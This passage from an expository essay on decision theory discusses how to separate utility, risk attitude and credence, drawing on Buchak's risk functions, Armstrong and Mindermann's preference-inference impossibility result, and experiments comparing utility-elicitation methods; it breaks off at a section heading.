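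With two outcomes, the formula is just *u*(worse) + *r*(*P*) · [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)]. Suppose a woman is indifferent between $42 for certain and a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing. We set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of $100 at 1. The toss is then worth *r*(0.5), so her indifference shows that

*u*($42) = *r*(0.5).

As in the earlier case of $40 and a coin toss, she may have curved utility and a neutral risk function, which makes both sides equal 0.5. She may instead have utility proportional to money and a cautious risk function, which makes both sides equal 0.42. Intermediate values such as 0.46 also fit.

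### Choices that separate utility from risk

More bets of the same type may not help to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose that on one explanation she has a neutral risk function and the utility of *x* dollars is (*x*/100)^0.8. On the other, her utility is *x*/100 and *r*(*P*) = *P*^1.25. Both make the coin toss worth $42, to the nearest dollar. A chance *P* of winning *x* dollars, and otherwise nothing, has a value of *P* · (*x*/100)^0.8 on the first explanation and *P*^1.25 · (*x*/100) on the second. The second value is the first raised to the power 1.25, so the two explanations rank all such bets in the same order.

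Gambles that guarantee some money are better at distinguishing the two explanations. A coin toss for $100 or $50 is worth about $74 to her if her utility is curved in this way, but only about $71 if her risk function is the explanation.

An observer who keeps the chances the same and varies the money can also measure the spacing of her utilities without knowing *r*. Suppose a coin toss pays $129 on heads and nothing on tails. He cuts the heads prize to $100 and asks her how much tails must pay to make up for the cut. He then puts that amount on tails, returns heads to $129, makes the same cut, and asks how much tails must pay now.

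| Explanation | Tails payment after one cut | After a second | After a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility proportional to money, *r*(0.5) = 0.42 | $21 | $42 | $63 |
| Curved utility, neutral risk function | $15.60 | $37.10 | $61.50 |

In the top row, the weights are 0.42 on heads and 0.58 on tails, and 0.42 × 29 = 0.58 × 21. Each cut lowers her utility on heads by the same amount, and the weight on tails never changes, so each increase on tails must add the same amount of utility, whatever *r*(0.5) is. Her utility is proportional to money over this range if the increases are all $21, and curved if they grow. Once the observer knows her utilities, he can find *r* at any probability from the certain sum she considers as good as a gamble with that probability.

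The same idea underlies the uniqueness theorem for Buchak's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its axioms require trade-offs of this type to be consistent whenever the gambles' outcomes put the events in the same order from worst to best. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy the axioms, those preferences determine one credence function, one risk function, and a utility function unique up to positive affine transformation. Utility can therefore still be determined when the decision rule contains an extra unknown, provided the observer knows the rule's general form and sees enough of the person's choices.

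Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in 1953. In one, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In the other, most prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Let *v* be the utility of $1 million on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $5 million. Under expected utility, the first preference requires 0.1 > 0.11*v*, so *v* must be below 10/11. The second requires *v* > 0.89*v* + 0.1, so *v* must be above 10/11.

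A risk function removes the conflict, and so does a fuller description of the outcomes. If *v* is 0.5 and *r*(*P*) = *P*², the first two gambles are worth 0.01 and about 0.006, and the certain million is worth 0.5 against about 0.495 for the lottery. Some defenders of expected utility instead describe the unlucky result of the last lottery as "nothing, and regret at having passed up a certain million". If that result has a utility below −4.5, both preferences fit with *v* still at 0.5 and a neutral risk function. The observer then has to decide whether the person weighs bad results heavily or finds one of them especially painful.

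The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two worries about the appeal to regret. If a theorist can always redescribe outcomes, expected utility may no longer rule out any preference. Redescription also requires impossible acts, as Savage's theory does, such as a gamble that makes someone regret giving up a guaranteed million that nobody offered. These are good reasons not to add regret to outcomes automatically, but it would be a mistake to leave it out for people who do feel it.

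### Why independence removes the risk function

If a person believes the stated chances and her preferences satisfy the independence axiom, her risk function must be neutral. If the woman with utility proportional to money and *r*(0.5) = 0.42 obeyed independence, she could replace any gamble with the certain sum she considers equally good, even when that gamble is a prize in a larger one.

A 25% chance of $100 is the same as a coin toss between nothing and her original coin toss. She can replace the original toss with $42, so the 25% chance is worth 0.42 × $42 = $17.64. A 75% chance of $100 is a coin toss between $100 and the original toss, so it is worth $42 + 0.42 × $58 = $66.36.

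If a coin decides whether she gets the 25% chance or the 75% chance, she has a 50% chance of $100 overall, which is worth $42 to her. But if she replaces the two chances with their certain equivalents, she has a coin toss between $17.64 and $66.36, which is worth 17.64 + 0.42 × 48.72 = $38.10. The two values differ, so she violates independence.

In general, if *r*(0.5) is *a*, the two calculations agree only when 3*a*² − 2*a*³ = *a*, so *a* must be 0, 0.5 or 1. The values 0 and 1 would mean she ignores one side of the coin, so 0.5 is the only sensible answer. The same replacements then give *r*(0.25) = 0.25 and *r*(0.75) = 0.75, and repeating them shows that *r* also equals *P* at the eighths, the sixteenths and so on. Since *r* never decreases, it must equal *P* everywhere.

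Someone who thinks coherence requires independence can therefore say that a coherent person's choices among lotteries determine her utility function, and that $42 is worth half as much to this woman as $100 once she has become coherent. Those who accept Buchak's theory deny that reason requires independence. They think she may already be coherent, and that revising her preferences to satisfy independence would remove a legitimate attitude to risk. Their critics reply that a person who violates independence will sometimes refuse free information, or make a plan and then want to abandon it.

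The argument also depends on stated chances. For events without them, such as rain, a risk function can have the same effect on preferences as a different credence. Suppose the walker's credence in rain is 0.7, and her risk function has *r*(0.7) = 0.6 and *r*(0.3) = 0.4. Rain then gets a weight of 0.6 and dry weather a weight of 0.4, whichever brings the better outcome. She therefore ranks every act that depends on the weather as if she had a credence of 0.6 in rain and no special attitude to risk. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a general recipe like this, in which a risk function undoes a distortion of the credences. It treats the result as a different psychology, but Zynda's new scale as a different notation.

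If her credences are probabilities, Savage's comparison of bets on rain with bets on coin tosses would show which explanation is right, because it measures her credence in rain whatever her attitude to risk. The two explanations differ in how likely she thinks rain is and how she treats risk, but her utilities are the same in both.

### When the whole procedure is unknown

Buchak's theory still assumes that people try to get what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They consider a machine that watches a person to learn what she wants. They describe her by a policy, which lists what she does in every situation, and a reward function, which scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. A planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including her decision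 rule, false beliefs, biases and lapses of memory.

A planner and a reward function fit the walker if the planner, applied to that reward function, produces her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has her complete policy, so watching her for longer would add no information. If she takes her umbrella whenever the sky is cloudy and leaves it whenever the sky is clear, at least three explanations fit her policy.

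| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest score | *R*: 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she most wants |
| Chooses the action with the lowest score | −*R*: −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |
| Follows her policy whatever the scores are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

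The planner in the bottom row ignores the reward function, so we could pair it with any other reward function and it would still fit her behaviour. Her behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any account of what she wants, which would be a serious problem for a machine that tried to help her. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function compatible with her policy.

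Economists have a counterpart to the middle row. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine a man with a clear notion of utility that expresses his desires and that we could even measure. He behaves as if he were minimising it, perhaps because of a mental problem or because he follows a rule of thumb unrelated to what he wants. His choices are perfectly consistent and can all be explained by a preference ordering, but that ordering is the reverse of his real one. Rubinstein and Salant call it absurd to treat the ordering inferred from his choices as a guide to his well-being, and conclude that economists cannot avoid assumptions about what goes on in people's minds.

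The example also works for lotteries. A man who always chose the lottery with the lowest expected utility would satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and their theorem would assign him −*u*. In the formula *au* + *b*, *a* has to be positive only because the theorem represents people as maximising. An observer who doubts that the man maximises doesn't know which end of the scale is the good one. Making the man more coherent wouldn't help, since he has no inconsistencies to remove.

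### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a theory in which a woman skilfully arranges to get the opposite of what she wants is not needlessly complicated, although it seems natural to reject it on those grounds. They measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

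A program that writes out the simplest planner and reward function that fit the walker can produce her policy with one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than this simplest explanation. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any row of the table. For the top row, the program gives a score of 1 to whatever the policy selects and adds a planner that picks the highest score. So all three rows are almost as simple as the simplest explanation.

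The argument about opposites starts with a sensible account of the walker, in which she likes to be dry, dislikes carrying things and makes a few familiar mistakes. If we negate the reward function and also make the planner negate any reward function before using it, the two minus signs cancel and her policy stays the same. The new program is barely longer than the old one, but it reverses all her likes and dislikes.

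These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol and every other account is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages that can express the basic instructions briefly. This restriction is mild, because a language that needed millions of symbols to express "minus" would be a strange way to measure simplicity.

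They also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the three in the table, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A sensible account has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of those people's preferences would have to include such details. It would also have to settle which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about that. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people gave different answers about which of Allais's choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

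This evidence shows that the sensible account is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than a list of everything the person does. The shortest way to produce that list might be to describe her real desires and biases and have a program compute her behaviour from them. The sensible account would then be about as simple as the three in the table. A tie would still not help anyone choose between them, and the argument about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture.

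### Assumptions about human beings

People who write programs to infer rewards restrict the planner so that they can get an answer. They commonly assume noisy rationality, meaning that a person chooses better options more often but not always. In its usual form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If taking the umbrella is worth 5 to the walker and leaving it is worth 4, she would take it about 73% of the time. If her utilities were reversed and the planner stayed the same, she would take it about 27% of the time, so the observer can now distinguish her utilities from the reversed ones.

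The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. Someone who makes the same mistake every day will seem to want its results. In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman addressed this by inferring people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. A later method starts with a noisily rational planner that has many adjustable parts, then fits it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann call this method a promising first try.

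These methods are consistent with the impossibility result because each one excludes most planners before using any data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions, because the restrictions determine what counts as approximately rational behaviour, and argue that no amount of observation could establish them. They add that people constantly judge what others want and what mistakes others make, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions of this type.

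A psychologist might reply that the odd explanations were never serious candidates. Meacham and Weisberg don't discuss planners, but their view of belief and desire supports this reply. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. A representation theorem would assign him the same beliefs and desires as before, which would now be wrong. They argue that beliefs and desires are also connected to fear, anger, perception and memory, so a correct account has to explain more than preference. For example, a woman who longed to be soaked would presumably be disappointed if she arrived home dry.

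Strictly speaking, her disappointment has the same problem, because a frown is also behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse planner could make her frown when she is pleased. Treating frowns as signs of displeasure requires an assumption about people, but that assumption is very well supported by the ordinary standards of psychology, and an observer seems to have no good reason to give it up. The impossibility result also concerns only a person's policy. It doesn't show that the same freedom would remain if we knew how her brain produces that policy.

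The reply is less useful when both explanations are psychologically ordinary. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Perhaps these shoppers enjoy getting a large percentage discount, so the trip for groceries has more utility. Or perhaps they want the $10 equally in both cases but mistakenly judge it relative to the total price. Meacham and Weisberg favour the second explanation, because if utility included every impulse and habit, it would fit any behaviour and so couldn't explain it. That is a reason not to put everything into utility, but some people do love a bargain, and general facts about human psychology don't show whether a particular shopper does.

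## What happens when the odds are varied in measurements on people

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees a utility function only for people who satisfy its axioms, and real people may not, even when they know all the probabilities. Since the 1970s researchers have tested whether they do by measuring the same person's utilities several times with different probabilities. Someone who maximises expected utility and believes the stated probabilities must produce the same utility curve every time, apart from mistakes.

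### Two standard methods

The walker's outcomes were scaled by the probability-equivalent method, in which an analyst offers a sure outcome and a gamble, then varies the gamble's chance of the best outcome until the person is indifferent between the two. The certainty-equivalent method fixes the chance and varies the sure outcome instead. The woman who was indifferent between $42 and a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing was answering this second type of question. An analyst who assumes expected utility would give her $42 a utility of 0.5, on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100.

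The analyst can find the sum with a utility of 0.25 by offering either another coin toss, this time for $42 or nothing, or a 25% chance of $100. If the person maximises expected utility, she will give the same answer to both.

McCord and de Neufville (1986) reported in *Lottery Equivalents* that the conventional methods produce utility functions that depend on the probabilities in the questions. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, describes how gambles with a higher chance of winning produce a higher utility curve, so a given sum tends to have more utility when measured with 75% gambles than with 25% gambles. Karmarkar had also found this effect in the 1970s.

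McCord and de Neufville linked the problem to the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue an option that carries no risk, so they compared lotteries with other lotteries instead of with certain sums. They also objected to using one answer in the next question, as the second coin toss does with the $42, because any error carries over and may grow.

### How weighted probabilities bend the curve

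Probability weighting can produce this pattern. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a version of prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. In this theory people judge results as gains or losses, losses count for more than equal gains, and each probability *p* of a gain enters the calculation as a weight,

*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.61 / [*p*^0.61 + (1 − *p*)^0.61]^(1/0.61).

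For gambles that offer a gain or nothing, *w* works like the risk function in Buchak's theory, except that it is meant to describe how people choose rather than what reason permits. It raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, so a 1% chance has a weight of about 0.055 and a 99% chance about 0.91. *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) describes this as the prevailing shape in experiments, with the least distortion at a probability of one-third and the most at two-thirds.

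Suppose a woman weights probabilities in this way and her utility is proportional to money, so that $25 has a utility of 0.25. She gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.421, so a coin toss for $100 is worth $42.10 to her, and a coin toss for $42.10 is worth about $17.70. She gives a 25% chance a weight of 0.291, so a single 25% chance of $100 is worth about $29. An analyst who assumes expected utility will therefore assign the utility of 0.25 to about $17.70 if he uses the two coin tosses, or to about $29 if he uses the single 25% chance.

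| Gambles used | Sum recorded at utility 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses only | $17.70 | $42.10 | $66.40 |
| One lottery for each utility | $29.10 | $42.10 | $56.80 |

Her utility seems to rise fastest below $17.70 and slowest above $66.40 when measured with coin tosses, but slowly, then quickly, then slowly again when measured with single lotteries. The utility of $25 is not 0.25 in either row.

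The example also reproduces the effect that Machina describes. An analyst who uses only 75% chances records a utility of 0.75 for $56.80. He then offers her a 75% chance of $56.80, which she values at about $32.30, so he records a utility of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 for $32.30. An analyst who uses 25% chances records a utility of 0.25 for $29.10, which is only slightly less than $32.30.

Comparing two lotteries doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the analyst asks what prize, won on a coin toss, would be as good as a 25% chance of $100. Under expected utility, that prize has a utility of 0.5. With these weights, the person will answer 0.291/0.421 × $100, or about $69, which is further from the correct $50 than the $42.10 from the ordinary method.

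### A discrepancy that weighting cannot explain

In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) devised a test that a person with any fixed weighting function should pass. They asked people for a certainty equivalent and later asked the same people a related probability question, or asked the two in the opposite order. If a woman says that $42 is as good as an even chance of $100, she should answer "an even chance" when asked what chance of $100 would be as good as $42. This holds whatever her weights and utilities are, because both questions describe the same indifference.

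Hershey and Schoemaker found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments. Their size depended strongly on how cautious a person's first answer was and on whether the questions concerned gains or losses. Hershey and Schoemaker showed that random errors could bias a measured curve, but not in the way they had observed. They also considered anchoring on earlier numbers, unequal attention to probabilities and prizes, strategic answers, regret, and attachment to what one already has, and found that none could explain the pattern by itself.

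Their preferred explanation was a change of reference point. In the probability question the certain sum stays fixed, so people may think of it as already theirs and see the gamble as a chance to gain or lose from there. Suppose a man has linear utility and no probability weighting, and values a coin toss for $100 at $50. When the analyst then asks what chance of $100 would be as good as a certain $50, he sees a possible gain of $50 and a possible loss of $50. If losses count double for him, he needs a chance *p* for which 50*p* = 2 × 50(1 − *p*), which is two-thirds. The analyst therefore records a utility for $50 of 0.5 from the first question and 0.67 from the second.

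### Trading one gain against another

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), Wakker and Deneffe proposed the trade-off method, which avoids both certain outcomes and probability calculations. The observer in the earlier coin example used a version of it by cutting the prize on heads and asking how much tails must pay to make up for it.

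In one of their experiments, participants imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation without knowing which. The common operation gave them 5 more years of life if they had disease 1 and 6 years if they had disease 2. The new operation gave them 2 years with disease 1 and *Y* years with disease 2. Each participant stated the *Y* that would make them indifferent between the two operations. That answer then replaced the 6 years in the common operation, and the participant chose a new *Y*. The average answers to four such questions were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years.

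We can treat these averages as one person's answers. Let *s* be the weight she gives to having disease 2 and *t* the weight she gives to having disease 1. Her first two indifferences are

*s* · *u*(11.3) + *t* · *u*(2) = *s* · *u*(6) + *t* · *u*(5)

*s* · *u*(17.0) + *t* · *u*(2) = *s* · *u*(11.3) + *t* · *u*(5).

Moving the terms with *s* to the left and those with *t* to the right gives

*s* · [*u*(11.3) − *u*(6)] = *t* · [*u*(5) − *u*(2)]

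*s* · [*u*(17.0) − *u*(11.3)] = *t* · [*u*(5) − *u*(2)].

The right-hand sides are the same, so the left-hand sides are equal. Dividing both by *s*, which only has to be positive, shows that going from 6 to 11.3 years adds as much utility as going from 11.3 to 17.0. The other two steps each add the same amount of utility for the same reason. The steps grow from 5.3 to 8.4 years, so each extra year adds less utility than the one before.

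Nobody needed to know the probability of disease 2. Participants were told that about 66% of older people with their symptoms had disease 1 and that the figure for young people was probably lower. They could interpret this as they liked. Wakker and Deneffe point out that an analyst could even say that one result would "probably" happen, as long as the person gave that word the same weight in every question. They expected most people to answer more reliably with stated probabilities, but left them out to make the test harder.

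### What the method still assumes

A person's weight for each event must stay the same from one question to the next. If the weight depends on which result is better, as in prospect theory, the better result must always come with the same event. The questions must involve only gains or only losses. There must also be an outcome large enough to make the person indifferent. Four participants were excluded from the analysis because no number of years would have made them indifferent in the last question. Each answer is used in the next question, so McCord and de Neufville's objection to linked questions applies here too.

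The method doesn't need state-independence to measure the relative spacing of the woman's utilities within one disease, but it does to compare the value of a year across diseases. All the differences on the left of the equations concern years of life with disease 2, so the equations give the spacing of her utilities for that disease even if a year is worth more to her with one disease than with the other. Similar questions could give the spacing for disease 1. If the two spacings differed, an analyst would know that her utility was state-dependent. But if every year were worth twice as much with disease 2, the spacings would match and the analyst couldn't detect the difference, just as an insurer can't tell how much more the paralysed man's wife would enjoy money if he recovered.

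That possibility matters when the analyst tries to work out what she believes. Suppose she maximises expected utility and, with a given disease, each year between 2 and 11.3 adds the same amount of utility. If a year has the same value with either disease, her first answer implies that 5.3*s* = 3(1 − *s*), so her credence in disease 2 is 0.36. If a year is worth twice as much with disease 2, the equation is 10.6*s* = 3(1 − *s*) and her credence is 0.22. So the trade-off method can measure the spacing of her utilities without her credences, but it can't find her credences without an assumption about how utilities compare between states.

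### How far apart the three methods were

Of 54 participants in the life-duration experiment, 41 gave answers that Wakker and Deneffe could analyse. After the trade-off questions, the participants answered certainty-equivalent questions about an operation with even chances of a longer or shorter life. Twenty also answered probability-equivalent questions.

| Utility according to the trade-off method | Years with that utility, from trade-offs | Years with that utility, from certainty equivalents | Chance that made a gamble as good as the years from trade-offs |
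|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 53.5% |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 69.8% |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 87.5% |

Under expected utility, the two columns of years would be identical, and the chances would be 25%, 50% and 75%. All the differences were statistically significant. Certainty equivalents made people look one or two years more cautious. Probability equivalents more than doubled the utility of 11.3 years.

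In a second experiment, 36 participants chose between foreign investments whose returns depended on an election. The utilities measured with certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from those measured with trade-offs. Among participants who answered the probability questions, the average chances they gave were 36%, 56% and 79%, all significantly above the predictions of expected utility.

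Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function predicts an answer of about 18% in the top row, well below 25%, but the averages were 53.5% for years and 36% for money. Something other than weighting must have raised them, and a shift in reference point could do so. Wakker and Deneffe also mention that people attend more to whatever they have to state, so asking for a probability may draw attention to the risk. Practice or fatigue may also have contributed, since every participant answered the three question types in the same order.

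People looked significantly more cautious about years of life than about money when measured with the standard methods. An analyst who assumed expected utility would conclude that people's utility for years was more curved. But the curvature was about the same for both when measured with the trade-off method, which suggests that the difference came from how people responded to risk.

### Correcting the measurements

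If we know how a person weights probabilities, we can correct the utilities we infer from her certainty equivalents by replacing each probability with its weight. The woman who values a 25% chance of $100 at $29.10 then has a utility of 0.291 for $29.10, instead of 0.25. She reached $17.70 through two coin tosses, each with a weight of 0.421, so its utility is 0.421 × 0.421 = 0.177. With these corrections, both rows of the earlier table give a utility proportional to money.

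Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind for the physician with an unconscious patient, with a further adjustment for the extra weight people give to losses. They tested it on 48 people who had answered all three types of question, and it removed the discrepancy between certainty and probability equivalents. The adjustment for losses is essential because probability weighting alone could not have produced the kind of discrepancy Hershey and Schoemaker found. Bleichrodt and colleagues took the sizes of both adjustments from prospect theory's general estimates, a step they call speculative. A correction that makes two methods agree might still not give the utilities the patient would endorse, which is a question about idealisation.

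### Asking people directly

An analyst can also ask people about the size of a gain without mentioning risk. Critics have long doubted that the answers are related to the utilities in a theory of choice. Economists mostly treat the answers as meaningless because they don't come from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar division among philosophers. Some define a person's utility function by her preferences, so that nothing else could be evidence about it, while others allow that she may have introspective access to it.

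Abdellaoui and colleagues compared the two kinds of measurement in an experiment with 47 economics students in France. They first used the trade-off method, with a one-third chance of the larger prize, to find six equal steps in utility starting from 5,000 francs (about $830). The first step ended at about 8,050 francs on average. They then asked what amount a student would prefer to 8,050 francs as strongly as he preferred 8,050 to 5,000, and continued upwards in the same way.

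| Steps above 5,000 francs | Average amount from trade-offs | Average amount from judged strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (taken from the trade-offs) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences between the columns was statistically significant. Abdellaoui and colleagues offer a psychological reason for the agreement. In a trade-off question, the student decides whether the attraction of a bigger prize makes up for a fixed disadvantage elsewhere, so he is already judging strength of preference indirectly.

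Abdellaoui and colleagues worried that students might have used the same rule of thumb for both tasks, so they also asked 34 of them for certainty equivalents. Gambles with a one-third chance of the better prize produced a curve close to the other two, but gambles with a two-thirds chance did not. When the answers to the latter were analysed under expected utility, 13,329 francs had a utility of two-thirds, whereas the trade-off method gave 18,023 francs for the same utility. The researchers then replaced the probability of two-thirds with a weight of 0.51, the typical figure from earlier studies. This gave 13,329 francs a utility of 0.51, close to the trade-off method's result of 14,244 francs for a utility of 0.5, and they no longer found a significant difference between any of the four curves.

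This is fairly good evidence for one underlying utility of money, especially because the weight came from other studies and wasn't chosen to make the curves match. Expected utility would require one utility function for these students' two-thirds gambles and another for their one-third gambles. The result also bears on the dispute between Harsanyi and Sen. Judged strength of preference is the kind of risk-independent measure Sen wanted, and its spacing was roughly the same as that of the utilities inferred from gambles after weighting was removed.

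The agreement was only rough, though. The judged amounts were higher at every step after the first, by 12.5% at the last. The experiment could detect the discrepancy of about a quarter in the two-thirds gambles, but it might well have missed a real difference half that size. The results are also group averages, which can follow a single curve even if many of the individuals do not. Abdellaoui and colleagues found nothing significant when they analysed students individually, and say that this would require much larger samples. The students were paid a fixed fee and the prizes were imaginary, because utility for sums small enough to pay out is too close to a straight line to be worth measuring.

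### Whether the weights are real

These corrections assume that people have a stable utility function and distort probabilities. *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents* (Wilcox, 2016) shows that people who maximise expected utility, but whose utility functions vary randomly, can have average certainty equivalents that look like the result of probability weighting.

Suppose a man is cautious half the time, with utility equal to the square root of money, and bold the other half, with utility equal to the square of money. A 10% chance of $100 is worth $1 to him when he is cautious and $31.60 when he is bold, an average of $16.30. A 90% chance is worth $81 and $94.90 respectively, an average of about $88. An analyst who looks only at the averages will think that the man overweights small chances and underweights large ones, although he never distorts a probability.

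His answers can also reproduce the discrepancy between coin tosses and single lotteries. On average, he values a 25% chance of $100 at about $28 and a coin toss at 47.9% of the prize. If his mood varies independently between questions, linking two tosses therefore gives a utility of 0.25 at about $23. Correcting for probability weighting would then produce a single stable utility curve for him, even though he doesn't have one.

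Random utility can't explain everything that weighting explains. Under expected utility, a person takes the safer option in both of Allais's pairs or the riskier option in both. If her utility for $1 million varies randomly in the same way for both questions, the safer option should be equally popular in each pair, but most people take it in only one. Machina cites several experiments with this result and many others with related patterns. These patterns show that expected utility doesn't accurately describe how people choose, but they don't establish that weights are the cause, because regret or another decision rule could produce some of them.

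Preference reversals are a problem for both weights and random utility. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a lower chance of a bigger prize. People often chose the safer bet but demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one. According to Machina, 127 of 173 participants in one experiment did this in every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by removing flaws in the design, but found the same reversals in both of their experiments.

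No combination of fixed utilities and weights can fit these answers, because whichever bet has the higher value should also have the higher price. Machina reports that many psychologists see choosing and pricing as separate processes, with no single set of preferences behind both. The agreement Abdellaoui and colleagues found doesn't rule this out. They narrowed down each indifference through a series of comparisons and avoided asking students to name a price, so a fifth curve based on selling prices might not have matched their four.

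## Further evidence that could separate belief from value

The trade-off method measures how a person's utilities are spaced within a state, but it can't show how a gain in one state compares with a gain in another. An observer who knew either the person's credences or how these gains compare could work out the other from her bets. Decision theorists have therefore looked for further evidence about either.

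The wife of the paralysed man is a good test case. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering, and an extra dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he does. Her bets therefore look like those of someone who thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering and values money equally either way.

### A neutral event or a neutral prize

In a 1926 essay, the philosopher Frank Ramsey called a proposition ethically neutral if two worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always equally good. How a coin lands is usually neutral in this sense. Suppose the walker prefers free hands to a soaking, but doesn't mind whether she gets free hands on heads and a soaking on tails, or the reverse. Ramsey would infer that her credence in heads is one-half. He could then use the coin to measure her utilities, and those utilities to measure her credences in other propositions.

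However, her indifference also fits a credence of one-third in heads if everything is worth twice as much to her when the coin lands heads. Her bets on the coin reveal her credence only if the coin is neutral, meaning that her utilities don't depend on how it lands. Tsakas treats Ramsey's condition as another name for state-independent utility. Ramsey could ask her whether she prefers a dry walk with heads or a dry walk with tails, but this would require a comparison of complete outcomes, which her bets alone don't provide.

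In his post *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi looks for a neutral prize instead of a neutral event. Money doesn't qualify. Someone who thinks hyperinflation is quite likely might still prefer getting $1 if there is no hyperinflation to getting $10 if there is, because the $10 would buy very little.

Chocolate tastes the same whatever happens to prices, but Matolcsi shows that using it as a prize fails to separate belief from value in a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between two bets. One gives her a chocolate if the coin landed heads, and the other gives her a chocolate if a new random number between 0 and 1 is below *p*.

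If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, betting on heads is worth 0.5 and betting on the random number is worth 0.5*p* + 0.5 × 2*p* = 1.5*p*, so she is indifferent when *p* is one-third. But if repeating a forgotten experience adds nothing, only her chance of getting at least one chocolate matters. Betting on the random number is then worth 0.5*p* + 0.5 × (2*p* − *p*²), and she is indifferent when *p* is about 0.382. The probability of heads inferred from her bets therefore depends on how much she values a repeated experience.

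Matolcsi's best candidate for separating belief from value is a bet whose prize is a new happy planet, so far away that nothing on Earth affects it. If he is indifferent between a planet that appears if there is hyperinflation and one that appears if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.10, he gives hyperinflation a probability of 10%.

The planet is too far away for hyperinflation to affect life there, but its value could still depend on whether hyperinflation happens. Someone who thought a happy planet twice as valuable when life on Earth was going badly would have the same indifference point with a credence of only about 5%. Matolcsi admits that the method fails for some questions. If he bets on the number of alien civilisations, for example, an extra planet may matter less when there are already many. If he bets on whether we live in a simulation, it isn't clear whether the planet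 would appear inside or outside it.

For ordinary questions, the planet is still a better prize than money. A person who values each happy life equally, however many others there are, has a reason to regard the planet's value as constant. But an observer has to know that she values lives this way before he can interpret her bets.

### Why stated chances are not enough

In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified Savage's theory by adding lotteries with stated chances. In their framework, an act assigns a lottery to each state, as if the result of a horse race decided which roulette wheel a person could play. They applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to these acts, so they didn't need infinitely many states, as Savage did.

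The axioms imply that she maximises a sum of expected utilities, one for each state, but they don't determine how much of each term is credence and how much is utility. Anscombe and Aumann therefore added an axiom that she ranks lotteries the same way in every state, and chose the representation in which her utilities are also the same in every state.

The lotteries provide a quick way to measure credence if that choice is right. An observer can describe a bet that pays the wife $100 if her husband recovers, then ask what chance of $100, paid whether or not he recovers, she considers equally good. The bet on recovery is worth 0.1 × 81 × 100 = 810 to her. A chance *q* of $100 in either state is worth *q* × (0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1) × 100 = 900*q*, so she will answer 90%. Economists avoid the effects of risk aversion by rewarding accuracy with a higher chance of a fixed prize, but this method leads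 to the same answer.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, criticises theorists for assuming that an act with the same outcome in every state also has the same utility in every state. He argues that no choice between acts could refute this convention, and calls using such restrictions for mathematical elegance "not good scholarship". This is slightly unfair to Anscombe and Aumann, because a person's choices can violate their axiom that preferences are state-independent. Only the further assumption that utilities are also state-independent is untestable.

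### Stipulating the probabilities of the states

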